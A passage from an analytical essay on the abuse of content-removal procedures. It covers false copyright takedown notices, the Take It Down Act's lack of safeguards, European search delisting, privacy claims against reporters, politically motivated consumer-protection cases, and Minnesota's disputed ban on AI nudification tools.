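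In 4.2% of the requests, the reported page did not match the work. For example, a sender acting for the singer Usher reported a film called *The House of Usher*. If the rate held for the whole archive, senders made about 4.5 million such mistakes in six months, or between 2 and 7 million after allowing for sampling error. The reviewers counted 28.4% of requests as questionable, mostly because the sender had not clearly identified the work or the copy (15.4%) or because the use might have been fair (7.3%). A questionable request can still be valid, but the reviewers gave senders the benefit of the doubt whenever the page had disappeared, so they probably missed some bad requests.

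Most requests about Google's image search came from individuals and small businesses, as a notice about the teacher's photo would. The team reviewed 1,732 of them and found 70.2% questionable. One person had sent more than half of the 1,732, all probably invalid, but without hers the rate was still 36.8%. In TorrentFreak's *28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are “Questionable”*, Joe Karaganis says human senders make more mistakes than software on average. Automation does harm because it produces more requests than people can check.

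A critique from Nova Southeastern University objects that Google helped fund the study, and that Google's compliance with 97% of requests is hard to reconcile with 30% of them being questionable. The study's researchers say that no funder influenced the work or reviewed it before publication. The 97% figure is weak evidence against the study, because a company that removes material before checking the requests will comply with questionable ones too. Even if every request Google refused was questionable, about nine in ten questionable requests would have succeeded.

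Seng, a law professor in Singapore, analysed three million notices sent to Google from 2011 to 2015 and found that almost all met the formal requirements but at least 5.5% had other flaws. A lower figure makes sense because a count on that scale relies on a program, which cannot easily judge fair use.

Nobody appears to have repeated the hand count on notices sent since 2013, so there is no comparable error rate for 2025 or 2026. The volume has kept growing. Waugh (2026), in *US copyright law has been weaponised to silence reporting around the world*, cites research suggesting that 100 reviewers at Google deal with more than a million requests a day. If they split the requests equally over an eight-hour day, each reviewer would have less than three seconds per request.

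### False notices against news reports

The mistakes in those samples were mostly careless. Other senders lie, and one common method is to copy an article, post the copy on another site with an earlier date, and report the original as the infringement. Techdirt's *Copyright As Censorship* (2022) reports that Shreya Tewari, a researcher at Lumen, found nearly 34,000 notices that appeared to misuse the procedure this way. Harvard Law School's *Shine on* describes how someone took over a Colorado woman's abandoned blog and filled it with backdated posts in Russian about a businessman with alleged ties to organised crime. A notice based on those posts then targeted a genuine investigation of him.

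Some takedown requests come from invented companies. Tax Policy Associates' *The invisible campaign to censor the internet* (2024) gives a first-hand account of an attempt to remove an article criticizing a public relations firm, and blames Google for trusting such requests. Other journalists seem to be affected by accident. In 2024 Lumen found a flood of requests that included local news pages unrelated to the supposed infringement, and the Berkman Klein Center's *More Local News Caught in Flood of Unrelated Copyright Takedown Requests* (2024) quotes Lumen's view that an automated system was probably responsible.

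In June 2026 somebody using the name DRF Corporation falsely told Google that an article in the trade magazine *Press Gazette*, which criticised a casino marketing company, copied a Reddit post on a different subject. Google dropped the article from its results and restored it after a few days. DRF had filed more than 10,000 removal requests, and Waugh found freelancers offering to file them from €20 each. Helsinki Times (2026) reported in October that false claims had kept some of its articles out of Google for months while its counter-notices waited in a queue.

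The law requires hosting platforms to tell publishers when they remove a post, but it does not require search engines to tell them when they remove a result. *Press Gazette* learned of the removal from people in the search industry. Google says that most of its copyright removals come from senders with a record of valid requests. The 2013 sample supports this, since 95.4% came through its programme for trusted senders. But a single false notice can still hide a newspaper's story.

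### Why lying is cheap

In November 2023 Google (2023) sued two men in Vietnam, Nguyen Van Duc and Pham Van Thien, who appeared to be linked to sites selling printed T-shirts. According to TorrentFreak's *Google Wins Lawsuit Against Scammers Who ‘Weaponized’ DMCA Takedowns*, they used invented names and celebrities' names to make false copyright claims against 117,000 web addresses, many belonging to rival shops. Neither man appeared in court. In September 2024 a judge barred them from sending false notices or opening new Google accounts. Google did not ask for damages. The ban will be hard to enforce because the men can invent new names.

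Smaller victims can sue under Section 512(f) of the Copyright Act, which covers anyone who knowingly misrepresents that material infringes copyright. The sender of a false notice owes only the losses that the victim can prove, plus legal costs. The platforms that Urban and colleagues interviewed thought such suits too slow and expensive to be worth bringing.

In 2007 Stephanie Lenz posted a 29-second video of her small son dancing to a Prince song, and Universal Music had YouTube remove it. She sued, and in *Lenz v. Universal Music Corp.* the federal appeals court for California and other western states held that a copyright owner must consider fair use before sending a takedown notice. But the court also held that the owner only has to believe sincerely that the use is not fair, even if that belief is mistaken. The parties did not settle until 2018.

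Gedlu (2026) reports in *Court Rules Against Citizen Journalists in DMCA Takedown Case* that a federal court in Massachusetts has now accepted an unreasonable and self-serving belief from the sender of a takedown notice. Under this rule, careless senders are not liable, and dishonest ones are liable only if the victim can prove what they were thinking. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which represents the journalists, planned to appeal.

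The threat of a perjury charge is also weak. The sender swears only to having the owner's authority, not that anyone copied anything. A man who claimed the newspaper's story as his own would probably be lying about his authority too, but Courtney Radsch, who studies attacks on journalists, told Waugh that she knew of no prosecution in any such case.

People also rarely use the counter-notice. Only one of the companies and copyright owners that Urban and colleagues interviewed had received more than a handful in a year. Uploaders who use it must give their name and address to whoever sent the takedown notice, and one company described cases in which allegedly abusive men had reported their ex-wives' pictures to learn where the women lived. Pirates also send dishonest counter-notices, especially from countries where the copyright owner is unlikely to sue.

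### The Take It Down Act's missing safeguards

The Take It Down Act lacks even these protections. It has no counter-notice process, does not require a platform to tell the uploader that it has removed a post, and sets no penalty for false requests.

EFF warned before the bill passed that platforms, especially small ones, would not have time to check requests and would rely on filters that also catch journalism, satire and legal pornography. It also objected that the removal duty was broader than the criminal offence. A prosecutor has to show that a picture is not a matter of public concern, but the removal duty has no such exception. In 2019 the *Daily Mail* published nude photographs of Katie Hill, then a member of Congress, and a California judge later dismissed her lawsuit because the pictures bore on her fitness for office. If someone posted them on a social network today, Hill could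 demand their removal and the platform would have two days to delete them, even though a court had treated them as protected speech.

The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative had campaigned for a federal offence for years, so its opposition to the removal rules carries particular weight. It called the rules highly susceptible to misuse and feared that the FTC would enforce them selectively, letting platforms friendly with the administration ignore victims. President Trump added to that fear in March 2025 when he told Congress he would use the bill for himself, saying nobody was treated worse online.

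The office of Senator Ted Cruz, who sponsored the bill with Senator Amy Klobuchar, replied that it was narrowly drafted and covered a computer-made image only if a reasonable person would take it for real. This defends the criminal offence better than the removal duty. A stronger argument for the Act is that a removal request has to concern an intimate image, whereas a copyright notice can be aimed at any text or picture. The man in the teacher's case could not plausibly use the Act against a newspaper story that did not show the picture. False requests are more likely to affect consenting adult performers, nude art and sex education.

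That limit works only if someone at the platform looks at the post. In the Michigan audit, X removed pictures based on copyright claims that were probably invalid, even though it had no 48-hour deadline then.

Nobody seems to have counted the false requests made in the Act's first six months. Platforms do not have to publish the requests they receive, and a public archive of links to alleged intimate images would harm the people in them. The FTC's complaints site takes reports of platforms that failed to remove something, so its records will contain little about platforms that removed too much. The lack of reported abuse is therefore weak evidence that there has been none.

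### Privacy claims against search engines and reporters

European privacy law also lets people ask a company to hide information, but the company refuses much more often. In *Google Spain* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice held that a person can ask a search engine to stop listing a page under their name if the information is inadequate, irrelevant or out of date and the public has no stronger interest in finding it. The page stays online. Google's published figures show that it has refused to delist about half of the addresses people have submitted.

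Google can refuse requests without much risk because the law requires it to weigh the public interest, and a refusal normally leads to a complaint to a data protection authority, which can take years. The high refusal rate could mean that many people try to hide things the public should know, or that Google is too strict, but in either case someone has judged the requests. In 2022 the Court of Justice added another check by ruling that a person who calls a page false must provide evidence that it is manifestly inaccurate.

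Publishers still have little say. In 2020 Sweden's data protection authority fined Google 75 million kronor, partly because Google told websites which of their pages it had delisted. The authority worried that a site would move the page to a new address, which is a real danger for someone like the teacher. But if Google doesn't notify publishers, a newspaper's story can disappear from searches without the editor knowing.

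Officials and wealthy people have also used data protection law against reporters. In 2018 Romania's data protection authority demanded that RISE Project, a group of investigative journalists, reveal where it got documents about a company linked to the leader of the governing party, and mentioned fines of up to €20 million. In 2020 *Forbes Hungary* had to recall an issue listing the country's richest people after the owners of an energy drink company obtained a court order based partly on the GDPR. The GDPR requires each country to make exceptions for journalism, so reporters' protection depends on how well national legislators and judges have done this.

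In the United States, the complaint is about the size of damages. The Illinois face-scan law, which also covers fingerprints, awards up to $5,000 per violation, and in *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023) the state's supreme court held that each scan was a separate violation. White Castle, a hamburger chain whose workers used their fingerprints to log in to its computers, estimated that it could owe about 9,500 people more than $17 billion. A claim with a 1% chance of winning that sum would have been worth $170 million, so a company had reason to settle even a weak one. The judges invited the legislature to reconsider the law.

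In 2024, the Illinois legislature amended the Biometric Information Privacy Act to limit each person to one recovery. Under that limit, White Castle would owe at most $47.5 million for collecting the fingerprints, or $9.5 million if it had only been negligent. The amendment reduced the pressure to settle without taking away anyone's right to sue, which suggests that the size of the award caused most of the problem.

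### Political targets under consumer law

An official with a grudge can start an FTC case, though a private enemy cannot. In May 2025 the FTC demanded internal documents from Media Matters, a liberal watchdog that had reported on ads appearing beside extremist posts on X. A federal judge blocked the demand that August, finding that it was probably retaliation for the group's reporting. In June 2026 the agency sued an educational nonprofit in transgender health. Techdirt calls the suit baseless and reports that a federal court had found a month earlier that the FTC's investigation of the nonprofit violated the First Amendment.

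Democratic officials have faced similar accusations. In 2023 New Jersey's attorney general used the state's consumer fraud law to demand donor records from a group of anti-abortion pregnancy centres, which took their objections to the US Supreme Court. The words "unfair" and "deceptive" are broad enough that officials of either party can apply them to organisations they dislike.

These targets could go to a judge before they had to pay a penalty, but they still had to pay lawyers, and a small group might give in or go quiet rather than fight. The FTC has the same discretion over platforms that leave intimate images up, but there have been no lawsuits so far, so nobody can tell whether politics affects its choices.

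### Broad offences and Minnesota's ban

Lying to the police is a crime, and a prosecutor who doubts an accusation can drop it. But legislators can write a criminal offence that covers people they did not have in mind. A 16-year-old girl in Maryland sent two friends a video of herself in a consensual sexual act. In 2019 the state's highest court upheld a finding that she had distributed child pornography, because the statute made no exception for the child depicted. In December 2023 police in Miami arrested boys aged 13 and 14 on felony charges for allegedly making fake nudes of classmates. Florida's law was meant to stop what the boys allegedly did, but a felony charge is severe for a 13-year-old. The South Korean figures suggest that such cases will be common wherever police enforce these laws vigorously.

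Minnesota has tried both a narrow law and a broad one. The narrow one makes it a crime to share private sexual images without consent. The state's supreme court upheld it in 2020 under strict scrutiny, the hardest test for a restriction on speech, which requires a compelling interest and the least restrictive means. Techdirt explains that the court relied on the law's limits. The law covers only intentional sharing of a narrowly defined kind of image that the sharer should have known was private, and it has seven exemptions, including ones for medical treatment, science and matters of public interest.

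The broad law is the ban on undressing tools that xAI is challenging. It forbids website operators, software developers and others to let users make a realistic image showing an intimate body part that did not appear in the original photo of an identifiable person (MPR News, *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit*, 2026). The ban applies even if the person consents, so a company that let the teacher make a nude of herself from her own holiday photo could owe $500,000. Only one legislator voted against it, which may help explain why nobody narrowed the ban.

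Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the ban on July 31 and again in September, mainly because xAI had waited about three months after the law passed and had not shown irreparable harm (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*). He did not decide whether the law violates the First Amendment. The US Justice Department had supported xAI (Klasfeld, 2026, *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban*). The latest ruling is the appeals court's October 2 pause, which it did not explain.

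Minnesota says it acted because tools such as Grok produce a "staggering amount" of child sexual abuse material. That is a strong reason for a law about children, but such material was already illegal, and Minnesota's law also covers adults. xAI's case has a weakness too, because it told the appeals court that Grok has rigorous protections against undressing real people. If so, the ban should affect it little. But American courts can strike down a law because it restricts too much of other people's lawful speech, so xAI could win even if it is not a sympathetic challenger.

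The EU's ban on undressing tools avoids the main objection because it covers only images made without consent and accepts reasonable safeguards as a defence. Minnesota could add both limits and keep its ban. Minnesota's broad statute is civil and its narrow one is criminal, so the choice of category did not cause the overbreadth.

### Four safeguards compared

The routes differ most in what happens between the complaint and the consequence.

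| Route | Who screens the claim | Who hears the other side | What a false claim costs | How an error is undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright notice | The platform, often with software | Nobody before removal | Proven losses, if the sender knew it was false | Counter-notice, with a wait of 10 to 14 business days; no such right for search results |
| Take It Down request | The platform, within 48 hours | Nobody | Nothing under the Act | Only through the platform's own appeals, if it has any |
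| Search delisting in Europe | The search engine, then a regulator if the person complains | Usually nobody, though the engine must weigh the public interest | Usually nothing | The search engine, a regulator or a court can restore the listing |
| Private lawsuit | The claimant's lawyer, then a judge | A judge, before judgment | The claimant's legal costs, and in much of Europe part of the winner's | Appeal |
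| Consumer protection case | The agency or attorney general | A judge, or the agency itself in some FTC cases | Little for the official; legal fees for the target | Appeal, or withdrawal by later officials |
| Prosecution | Police and a prosecutor | A court, with proof beyond reasonable doubt | Possible prosecution for a false report | Dropped charges, acquittal or appeal |

Copyright's notice procedure is especially easy to abuse, but property law in general is not, because a copyright lawsuit has the same safeguards as any other private suit. The Take It Down Act imposes a consumer protection duty on platforms, but it borrows the notice procedure and removes the poster's chance to reply.

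The delisting row shows that a company can take requests from anyone and still refuse many of them. How often it refuses seems to depend on what it risks by refusing, which is much less for a delisting request than for a copyright notice or a Take It Down request.

The teacher would lose little if the Act had better safeguards. A platform could remove her picture within 48 hours, then notify the uploader and let him object without learning her address. The Act could also penalize people who send requests they know to be false. This would not put her at risk, though the penalty should not apply to victims who make honest mistakes. In 2016, Urban and colleagues proposed similar changes for copyright, including a declaration under penalty of perjury that the claim itself is accurate, but Congress has not adopted them.

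### Counting both kinds of mistake

The most useful evidence would be a random sample of Take It Down requests, reviewed by hand as Urban and colleagues reviewed copyright requests. Researchers could examine the pictures in confidence, and the FTC could require platforms to supply the records. If about 4% of requests concerned something that was plainly not an intimate image, the Act would be about as error-prone as automated copyright notices were in 2013. A much higher rate would support EFF's position. A much lower rate would suggest that the Act's narrow subject matter protects lawful speech even without a counter-notice.

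The sample should also count the valid requests that platforms refused or ignored. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2015), in its list of studies of wrongful removal, notes that there is little data on this opposite error. Neither count means much alone, because a platform could avoid every wrongful refusal, the error that concerns victims, by deleting everything on request, or avoid every wrongful removal, the error that concerns EFF, by deleting nothing.

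The appeal in the Massachusetts case could show whether penalties deter false notices. If the appeals court requires a sender's belief to be reasonable, and false notices from identifiable American senders then fall while anonymous ones do not, penalties deter only people who can be sued. Platforms would then have to check senders' identities, as X did when it requested an official ID on its nudity form, and some victims would find that hard to provide.

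In the Minnesota case, the appeals court's reasons will matter more than the result. If the court objects to the law's lack of a consent rule, legislators elsewhere can copy the ban and add one. If it holds that any ban on the tool restricts too much speech, however carefully drafted, American states will have to rely on removing pictures and pursuing the people who make them.
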